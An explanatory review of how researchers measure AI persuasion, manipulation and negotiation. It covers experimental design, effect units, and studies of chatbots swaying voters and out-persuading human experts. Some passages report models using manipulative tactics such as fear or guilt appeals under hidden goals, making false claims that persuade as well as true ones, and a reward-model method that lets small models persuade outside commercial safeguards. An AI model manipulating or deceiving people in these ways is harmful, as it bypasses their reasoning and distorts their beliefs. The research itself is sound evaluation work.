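# How the persuasive, negotiating and strategic abilities of AI models are measured

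## What is being measured, and in what units?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Researchers now test how well these models argue with voters, ask for donations, haggle over prices, run simulated shops and pick shares. Political scientists want to know whether chatbots can change people's opinions, and economists want to know whether software agents strike good bargains. AI developers and governments want to know whether such skills make a model dangerous to release. These questions are somewhat urgent because hundreds of millions of people already come across AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

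The tests come from separate fields that use different terms and units, so two studies can both report "12 points" for unrelated quantities.

### The abilities and their names

Researchers in this field mostly use "persuasion" to mean changing what a person believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. For example, a neighbour might use accident figures and a map to persuade a doubtful resident to support a new cycle lane. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) adds that the target must in principle be able to resist, which excludes coercion. Some authors use the word only for honest argument. The broad sense suits experiments better, because a model told to change someone's mind will probably mix sound arguments with dubious ones, and the two can be hard to tell apart, as when a speaker mentions only the true facts that favour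 her side.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading the person's reasoning. A man who reminds his sister that she missed their father's funeral just before asking her for a loan is manipulating her, even if every word is true. Deception is manipulation that works by creating a false belief, which is also possible without lying. A car seller who truthfully says that the car passed its inspection in March, but doesn't mention that the gearbox failed in April, is deceiving the buyer.

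These definitions are harder to apply to software than to people because they depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition based on behaviour instead, under which a system making a claim is persuading if it acts as though the claim is true and deceiving otherwise. Researchers can check which it is doing by changing its inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes.

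That definition excludes deception from persuasion, whereas Jones and Bergen include it. A footnote in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), a submission on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, describes harmful manipulation as distorting beliefs or behaviour "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", which makes persuasion one means of manipulation. The same experiment could therefore count as evidence of manipulation under one definition but not another. Most published experiments measure persuasion in the broad sense, so a reader who wants to know about manipulation has to look at what the model wrote.

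Negotiation means settling terms with someone who wants different ones. The buyer and seller of a second-hand bicycle both prefer a sale to no sale but disagree about the price. Persuasion can help, but a buyer may get a good price just by knowing when to hold out, without changing any of the seller's opinions.

Strategic ability is broader still. It is skill at choosing actions whose payoff depends on what other parties do. A café owner deciding whether to cut the price of coffee has to guess whether the café across the road will follow, even if the two owners never speak. Share trading is similar, because someone who buys shares to resell them gains only if others later pay more.

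Research skill is the comparison for all of these. It is the ability to do scientific and engineering work, especially work that improves AI systems, such as finding a way to train an equally good model at half the cost. Testers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### Why there is no answer key

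*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that a computer can automatically verify whether an answer in programming or mathematics is correct. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. Testers can run thousands of such problems overnight, and developers can train a model on the results.

A persuasive message has no fixed measure of success, because an argument that wins over one listener may irritate another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, concludes that fixed question sets cannot measure whether manipulation succeeds, because it succeeds only if a person changes their view. Using a second language model to play the person is cheaper, but it may be a poor substitute. In the study, Google DeepMind's own model used manipulative tactics more often in simulated dialogues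 than with real participants.

A negotiation score also means little unless the reader knows who the opponent was, because a seller will get a better price from a buyer who concedes easily than from one who doesn't. Trading is somewhat different because the result can be measured to the penny. But that result reflects luck as well as skill, and it doesn't show what the right decision would have been.

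Persuasion has a further difficulty of its own, which is that a single success shows very little. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but when someone changes their mind after talking to a model, nobody can observe what that person would have thought without the conversation. People change their answers for many reasons, including being asked the same question twice. The remedy is the randomized controlled trial, borrowed from medicine, which compares people who talked to the model with similar people who didn't.

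### The basic experiment

Researchers recruit many people, usually online, and ask each of them how far they agree with a statement. A computer then randomly assigns some to talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and the rest to a control group that gets no such argument. Afterwards everyone answers the original question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so if they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the conversation.

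Suppose 2,000 people rate a policy from 0 (total disagreement) to 100 (total agreement), and both halves start with a mean of 53. After the experiment the control group stands at 54 and the group that talked with the model at 62. The persuasive effect is

62 − 54 = 8 percentage points (pp).

The model's persuasive effect is 8 points, which is the 9-point rise minus the 1-point rise in the control group. The control group heard no persuasion, so its rise estimates the change that would have happened anyway.

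To compare this 8-point shift with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around their mean. With an SD of 25, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. In a group whose opinions are closer together, with an SD of 15, the same shift becomes 0.53 SD. A study that recruits like-minded people will therefore show a larger effect in this unit than one that recruits from a whole country, even if opinions shift by the same number of points.

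A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 25 pp, the margin is 1.96 × 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 2.2 pp, so the interval around an estimate of 8 pp runs from 5.8 to 10.2 pp. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from 1.1 to 14.9 pp, which is compatible with both almost no effect and a very large one. This is why these studies are so large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 76,977 participants, partly to compare many models and prompts whose effects differ by only 1 or 2 pp.

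The opening question earns its place here too. Most of the spread in people's final answers was there at the start, and a statistical adjustment can remove that part. If opening and final answers correlate at 0.8, the margin in the example shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.3 without a single extra participant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, fit a model of this kind, here with two labels in plain words:

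after ~ before + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)

The statistical model predicts the final attitude from the opening attitude, the issue, the experimental group and the number of conversations the participant has already had. The coefficient on "group" is the persuasive effect. The last two terms account for one persuader holding many conversations and one participant possibly taking part in several. Treating those conversations as unrelated would generally make the interval too narrow.

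That 2026 study is a good template for the rest of the design. Its attitude score is the mean of three 0–100 questions, which makes it less sensitive to the wording of any one of them. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The control was an active control, meaning that the control group also did something comparable, in this case chatting with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so that the mere experience of a chat cannot explain the result. The team also used preregistration: before collecting data they published their planned outcomes and analyses, which stops researchers from picking whichever measure happened to come out best. (A later follow-up survey was not preregistered.)

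Dropout can bias even a carefully designed experiment. If people annoyed by a chatbot leave before the final question, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the first two of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the dropout rate, though only 4 to 5% overall, varied by condition. They recalculated the comparison between AI and human persuaders under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the AI's advantage remained.

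### What the units hide

An average effect of 8 percentage points can mean that everyone moved 8 points, or that one person in ten moved 80 and the others did not move. These are very different outcomes for an election, and the average effect should not be read as the percentage of people who changed sides.

"Percentage points" can also refer to different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven experiments in one table, where +40 pp is a rise in the error rate of people a model was trying to sabotage and +12 pp is a shift in agreement with political statements. These figures don't show that the first model was three times as persuasive as the other.

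Experiments on behaviour need other units. When participants can give away part of a £1 bonus, an increase of one percentage point in the share given means an extra penny per person on average. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, some teams report an odds ratio. If 40% of the treated group and 25% of the control group sign, the odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, and their ratio is 2. This can be misread as meaning that the treated group is twice as likely to sign, when it is 1.6 times as likely.

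Relative percentages cause a similar problem because they can be correct and still make a small difference sound large. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, an absolute difference of 2.94 percentage points.

### Trying, succeeding, and trying as hard as possible

Efficacy is how much a model's attempts to manipulate people change their beliefs or behaviour, and propensity is how often the model uses a given manipulative tactic. A salesman who uses many manipulative tactics but sells nothing has high propensity and low efficacy. If propensity predicted efficacy, researchers could estimate efficacy by counting tactics in a transcript, which is far cheaper than running an experiment on thousands of people.

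In the evidence so far, models that use manipulative tactics more often do not reliably change more people's views. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and, in one version, told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, those tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views. Both the frequency of the tactics and their effect still matter, because a model that often tries to frighten people has a fault even if it fails. According to a summary by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers examine propensities as well as capabilities.

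*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) formally distinguishes capabilities from propensities. A capability is a hidden property, and more of it always makes success more likely. A propensity has an ideal range, and success becomes less likely above or below it. Willingness to concede in a negotiation is a propensity, since a negotiator who never concedes loses deals and one who always concedes gets a bad price. The paper warns that many tests confuse the two. For example, a model that refuses to argue for a policy scores zero on persuasion, although it may be able to argue well.

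A score depends on how hard the testers worked to bring the ability out. This work, called elicitation, includes prompting, extra training and tools. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across their conditions. They then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, prompt and training was predicted to be the most persuasive, and found an effect of 15.9 percentage points there. The higher figure is the better guide to what a determined campaign with competent engineers could achieve. Neither figure describes an ordinary chat about politics, because even the average comes from models instructed to persuade.

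### Compared with what?

An effect is always a difference from some point of comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. The table extends the worked example with invented numbers. The group that talked with the model ends at 62 in every row.

| Comparison group | Its mean afterwards | Apparent effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive contact | 54 | 8 pp |
| Read a leaflet | 58 | 4 pp |
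| Talked with an ordinary person | 59 | 3 pp |
| Talked with an expert | 61 | 1 pp |

The comparison in the first row tests whether the model can persuade at all. For a campaign manager deciding how to spend a budget, comparing the model with a leaflet or advert is more useful, since voters almost always hear something.

Human comparisons need the most care, though they look straightforward. Four of the seven experiments in the safety report's table have no human baseline, and where one exists, the humans may be bored crowd workers paid a flat fee, who are a weak standard for a model to beat. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is unusual in using increasingly strong opponents, from random members of the public to winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. It offered cash prizes and gave the stronger groups notice to prepare.

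In bargaining and business games, testers can apply a stricter standard, the theoretical optimum. If a buyer would pay up to £300 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as £200, there is £100 to divide, and a tester who set both limits can calculate exactly what share the model captured. A model can outperform other models and still capture only half of the available money.

The benchmark for traders is the market index, the average result of a broad basket of shares. A model that earns 12% in a year when the index rises 15% has made money but done worse than a customer who bought the whole basket and held it.

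## Can AI change political views better than skilled people?

### Early comparisons

The first experiments compared short written messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models, on Americans in late 2022. Some participants read a message from a model, others read one by a member of the public, and a control group read about an unrelated topic. The models' messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and the human messages by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the effects were 1.8 and 2.4 points, respectively. Both differences between the AI and human messages were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

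A conversation lets the persuader answer objections, but at first AI wasn't clearly ahead there either. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes, each against either GPT-4 or another participant. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the human opponents unless it received details such as the other person's age, education and politics. With those details, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. GPT-4 was handicapped by instructions that limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so the humans wrote more than it did.

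Ordinary people may also argue badly because they have no reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders for success. The persuaders tried to talk quiz takers into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and 59.9% when it was a person. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, perhaps because people noticed that some of its advice was bad. Few people have strong feelings about quiz questions, so the results apply only loosely to politics.

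*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including all three of these. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 SD, or half a point on a scale with an SD of 25. The results varied widely around that average, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a single message.

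Few early studies compared AI with skilled persuaders. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages, which were about the same length, were 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average. The whole lead came from right-leaning positions, while GPT-4 and the consultants were equally persuasive on left-leaning ones. All of the consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for positions they didn't hold.

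Debate is a harder test because each side has to respond to the other. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. In this format, two sides argue over a motion and an audience decides who won. The model won 51.2% of the time, effectively a draw, and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for evidence or originality.

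### Experiments before three elections

Attitudes to a smoking ban are probably easier to change than a voter's choice of president. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, reports tests of chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. A Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the US experiment. Researchers asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the other person's views. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Each conversation had only three rounds of messages, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu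 and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in conversations about policy in the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effects were probably smaller in the US partly because most Americans already had firm opinions about both candidates.

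Much of the persuasion seems to have come from facts. The model became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using them. They also looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, though those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

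Waldron puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison is useful to a campaign manager but loose, because the advert figures come from other experiments and voters give a short advert much less attention than a conversation. Lin and colleagues did not test human persuaders, and a good canvasser with the same three rounds of messages might have done as well.

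### Opponents of increasing skill

Hackenburg and colleagues added the missing comparison with human persuaders in their 2026 experiments, the first three of which concern political attitudes. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Persuaders argued for a stance on one of ten British policy issues in text conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A program randomly assigned each arriving participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online then, or a neutral chat that served as the active control.

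The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.1. All were told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's 2025 study. They were compared with four groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | Ordinary Prolific users | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
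| Elite debaters (56) | World-championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff of a UK fundraising firm who received the issues a week in advance | 5.9 pp |

The experts had good reasons to try. The team offered cash bonuses of £1,000, and paid the canvassers £140 an hour on top of a chance at the prizes. The canvassers were also very experienced, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved attitudes by 6.9 points relative to the control group, a little over half of what the AI managed in the same study. (AI also beat canvassers from this firm at raising donations.)

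The elite debaters did only about 3.6 points better than random members of the public, while the AI did 4.6 points better than the debaters. Persuaders within each group differed even less in their true effectiveness, with an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The AI's average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points, and on these estimates no individual came close to it. However, the elite debaters held only about 18 conversations each, which is too few to identify an exceptional persuader with confidence.

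### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters might have lost because they were new to this kind of contest. Their practice conversations had familiarised them with the chat interface but had given them no feedback on how persuasive they were. Forty-three of them returned for Study 2 and received a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. According to Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, the tool also showed them their old transcripts, how far each conversation had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have written at any point.

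Coaching probably helped the debaters a little. When they are compared only with AI conversations from the same study, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. Some of that improvement may be due to which debaters chose to return. Their messages grew only slightly, from an average of 54 words to 59, and they took slightly longer over each reply. The AI averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second.

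The researchers then tested whether this difference in output explained the AI's lead, by holding some AI persuaders to the debaters' pace. Delaying the replies by about 92 seconds was easy. Controlling their length was harder, because models told to write around 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The team therefore reset the requested length each day, using the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The request for the second half is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51. In the end the slowed AI averaged 55 words per message.

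At that pace the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, and the debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive. This is better evidence than a correlation because participants were randomly assigned to the slowed version. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which matters more. Participants may also have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for every reply.

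### Why output might matter

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The count includes statements such as "rents rose 9% last year" but not opinions such as "renters deserve better". An automated system extracted the claims from the transcripts and checked them by searching the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI.

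Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies, average claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). This figure comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. When the AI went from 37 claims to 12, about 1.6 halvings, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per halving. Among the human conditions alone, those with more claims also had larger effects.

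After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings were also consistent with the number of claims explaining the difference. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 0–100 scale, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt by only about 7. They also rated the slowed version as more human-like.

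This evidence is weaker than the speed experiment because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims each persuader made. Curious participants may draw out more claims by asking more questions, and may also be easier to persuade. The R² is also higher than it would be for individual conversations, because it is based on 13 averages and averaging removes most of the variation between people. Even if making more claims does change people's views more, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

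Other explanations had less support. Liu and colleagues had suggested that models persuade better because they sound more certain, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. Choosing facts over feelings did not explain why people were less persuasive either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, shared values or open questions, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

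### How far the lead extends

Clark quotes the June 2026 version of the paper, which called AI more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The November revision limits the conclusion to text conversation and to the experts the team tested. The narrower wording is right, mainly because text favors the AI. A debater who writes 54 words every 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, including the time to read the other person's reply. The AI's advantage in output should be smaller in speech, because most people speak several times faster than that and the AI would have to slow down to a pace a listener could follow.

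It is less certain whether people are also better persuaders in person. Canvassers normally rely on their voice and manner, which could not help them here. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled listening did not increase the effect of a video conversation.

The chat software also limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had spent days collecting statistics therefore had to retype each one during the conversation. Real campaign staff would have prepared answers ready to send.

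The participants were strangers to their persuaders, and a message from a friend or family doctor may carry more weight than any stranger's. They were also paid volunteers, so the study is weak evidence about voters who would close the chat window after one message. Among the volunteers, the AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups and in people's first sessions, so it doesn't depend on one type of participant or on people who came back many times. Most of the effect had faded when the team surveyed participants again months later.

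Finally, the experts were debaters and fundraisers. Competitive debaters train to impress judges rather than to change the mind of the person they are talking to. The study included no salespeople, negotiators or politicians, some of whom change people's minds for a living and might have done better.

### Is a lead in volume a lead in skill?

The AI may have won because it wrote faster. At equal speed and length the two sides tied, which suggests that the AI's individual messages were no better than a good debater's. The accuracy of the claims doesn't seem to explain the lead either, because false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A persuader who refuses to invent statistics is therefore at a disadvantage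 against one who invents them, though few people would call that a lack of skill. On average, some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

On the other hand, speed alone would not let most people match the AI. Making 37 relevant claims about housing or immigration in a quarter of an hour takes a lot of knowledge as well as fast typing. The experiment slowed the AI down but didn't speed the humans up, so it can't show how many good claims a debater would have made if they could type faster. The slowed AI also tied with some of the world's best debaters after they had practised against it, which is a strong result.

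The distinction hardly matters to a campaign that wants to change minds through online chat, because the campaign has no reason to slow its software down. It matters more where the format limits how much anyone can say. In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier test against consultants, messages were of equal length, and GPT-4 matched the consultants on positions they believed in. Leaflets, short adverts and televised debates with two-minute turns all have such limits, so a 5-point lead in unrestricted text chat is a poor guide to how AI would do in them.

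## What makes one model more persuasive than another?

If making more claims helps AI out-persuade people, it might also explain why some models persuade better than others. Much of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a 2025 study in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information each model had about the person it was talking to.

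### Separating the factors

The 76,977 participants were British adults on Prolific. Each rated their agreement with statements about an issue and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model for two to ten turns, averaging seven turns in nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies it followed and whether it saw personal information about the participant. Because the strategy didn't depend on the model, people whose chatbot told stories talked to the same mix of models, on average, as people whose chatbot cited facts. Any difference beyond chance in the two groups' final opinions therefore came from the strategy.

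Size is harder to isolate, because a developer's largest model usually differs from its smaller ones in post-training too. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by taking open models, whose files anyone can download and modify, and giving them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. They also tested commercial models as sold. Their measure of size was the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, which ranged over more than four orders of magnitude. Across all the models, a straight line fitted well:

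persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation)

where a is a constant. Ten times as much computation adds 1.59 percentage points, and doubling it adds only 1.59 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5 points. Among the open models with identical post-training, the gain per tenfold increase was slightly larger, at 1.83 points. Among commercial models it was 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size was little help in predicting which of them would persuade best.

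The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, more than twice the gain the trend line predicts for a tenfold increase in size. Closing that gap through size alone would take about 160 times as much computation. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, since the two versions are thought to be the same size. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but the newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably several times larger.

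### Choosing the best of twelve replies

OpenAI's post-training is secret, so the team also tried methods of their own. The more successful one used a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's replies. It worked as follows:

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinions before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how far the person's opinion would eventually move.
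3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a woman says she opposes new housing because local roads are already full. One candidate reply might cite a study of traffic near new estates, another might suggest a bus route, and a third might repeat an earlier point about rents. The reward model picks the reply that most resembles those that persuaded people before. The persuading model itself doesn't change.

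Choosing the best-scored reply helps only if the replies differ in their effects and the scores help predict those effects. If the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scores correlate with them at ρ, the best-scored of 12 replies should beat an average one by about 1.63 × ρ × σ. With 20 replies the multiplier rises only to 1.87, so making the replies more varied helps more than adding more of them.

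The reward model added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 on open models. It added 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8 on commercial models, perhaps because their replies to the same message were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this had no detectable effect on persuasion.

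The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This matched the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much computing power could therefore build a strong persuader and avoid the safeguards on commercial products. It would still need a reward model, and the one used here was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

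### Instructions and personal information

A model's persuasiveness depends partly on the instructions it is given. In the study, a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60, the largest effect of the eight strategies. Moral reframing (tying a policy to values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's own views at length) both came from earlier research on human persuaders, and both did worse than the basic instruction.

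Personalisation, which means adapting the argument to the individual, has caused much more public concern than fact-heavy prompts. The team tried three versions:

- showing the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation
- training the model on conversations that included such details, along with age, gender, education and politics
- giving the same details to the reward model so that it could choose replies to suit the person

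Together, the personalisation methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than 1 point. The combined gain was about a fifth of the gain from instructing the model to use facts.

This seems to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' debates, in which GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than people only when it had its opponents' personal details. But that study was far smaller, and a significant result in one condition but not in another doesn't show that the two conditions differ. The larger study compared personalised and unpersonalised AI directly, so its estimate is the better guide. That estimate may understate what a company could do with years of someone's messages or purchases, which none of the three versions used. Even an unpersonalised chatbot adapts to a person somewhat, because it answers what they write.

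### How much claim density explains

Strategies that led models to make more claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the facts instruction and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that these factors could explain.

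That leaves more than half unexplained. The reward model, for example, added an average of only 1.15 claims to open models' conversations. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The rest presumably came from choosing claims that suited the conversation better, or from something other than claims.

### Frontier models against campaign adverts

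*Levers* did not compare chatbots with campaign adverts, and its newest models date from early 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four developers on two American issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

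In the first experiment, in August 2025, 12,988 people either talked with a chatbot, watched a 30–60 second advocacy video or went into a placebo group. The chatbots argued for the lower fees or against the higher minimum wage. The second experiment, that November, had 6,157 participants and used newer models from three of the developers. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, and no group watched an advocacy video.

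The outcome was the percentage of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so an effect of 20 points means 20 more people in every hundred took that side than in the placebo group. These figures can't be compared with those in *Levers*, which are average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

| Developer | August: immigration | August: minimum wage | November: both issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
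| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign advert | 13.5 | 5.9 | not tested |

Every model was more persuasive than the video adverts. The immigration comparison is more reliable than the minimum-wage one because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk to a chatbot. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. A typical August conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what a speaker can say in a one-minute video. But an advert can reach people who would never agree to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot.

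Claude came first and Grok last or close to last in each column. On the minimum wage in November, Claude's 6.0-point lead over Grok is unlikely to be chance, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be. The ranking also depends heavily on how each model responds to its instructions. Each figure averages the results of two instructions, a plain one to persuade and the facts instruction from *Levers*. Under the plain instruction in November, GPT-5 came first with 20.4 points and Claude second with 17.4. When told to rely on facts, Claude rose to 20.3 while GPT-5 fell to 11.0, the lowest of the four.

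### Do instructions to use facts still help?

That fall is the clearest conflict with the earlier study. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the facts instruction in August, at 12.7 points compared with 17.1 without it. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made little difference in either experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence that it hurts GPT is stronger, because the August gains for Claude and Grok were less than 1 point each and could have been due to chance.

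To find out why, the team had GPT-5 mini read batches of conversations and suggest what distinguished the successful ones. They condensed its suggestions into ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations for each. People's opinions moved most when the chatbot urged an action, such as signing a petition, and least when it rebutted what they said. Citing named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change.

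These ratings are weak evidence about what causes persuasion. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded, or rebut someone because they are resisting. Direct calls to vote were among the less effective strategies in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. A rating for named sources is also different from a count of claims, since "most renters move within five years" is a checkable claim that names no source.

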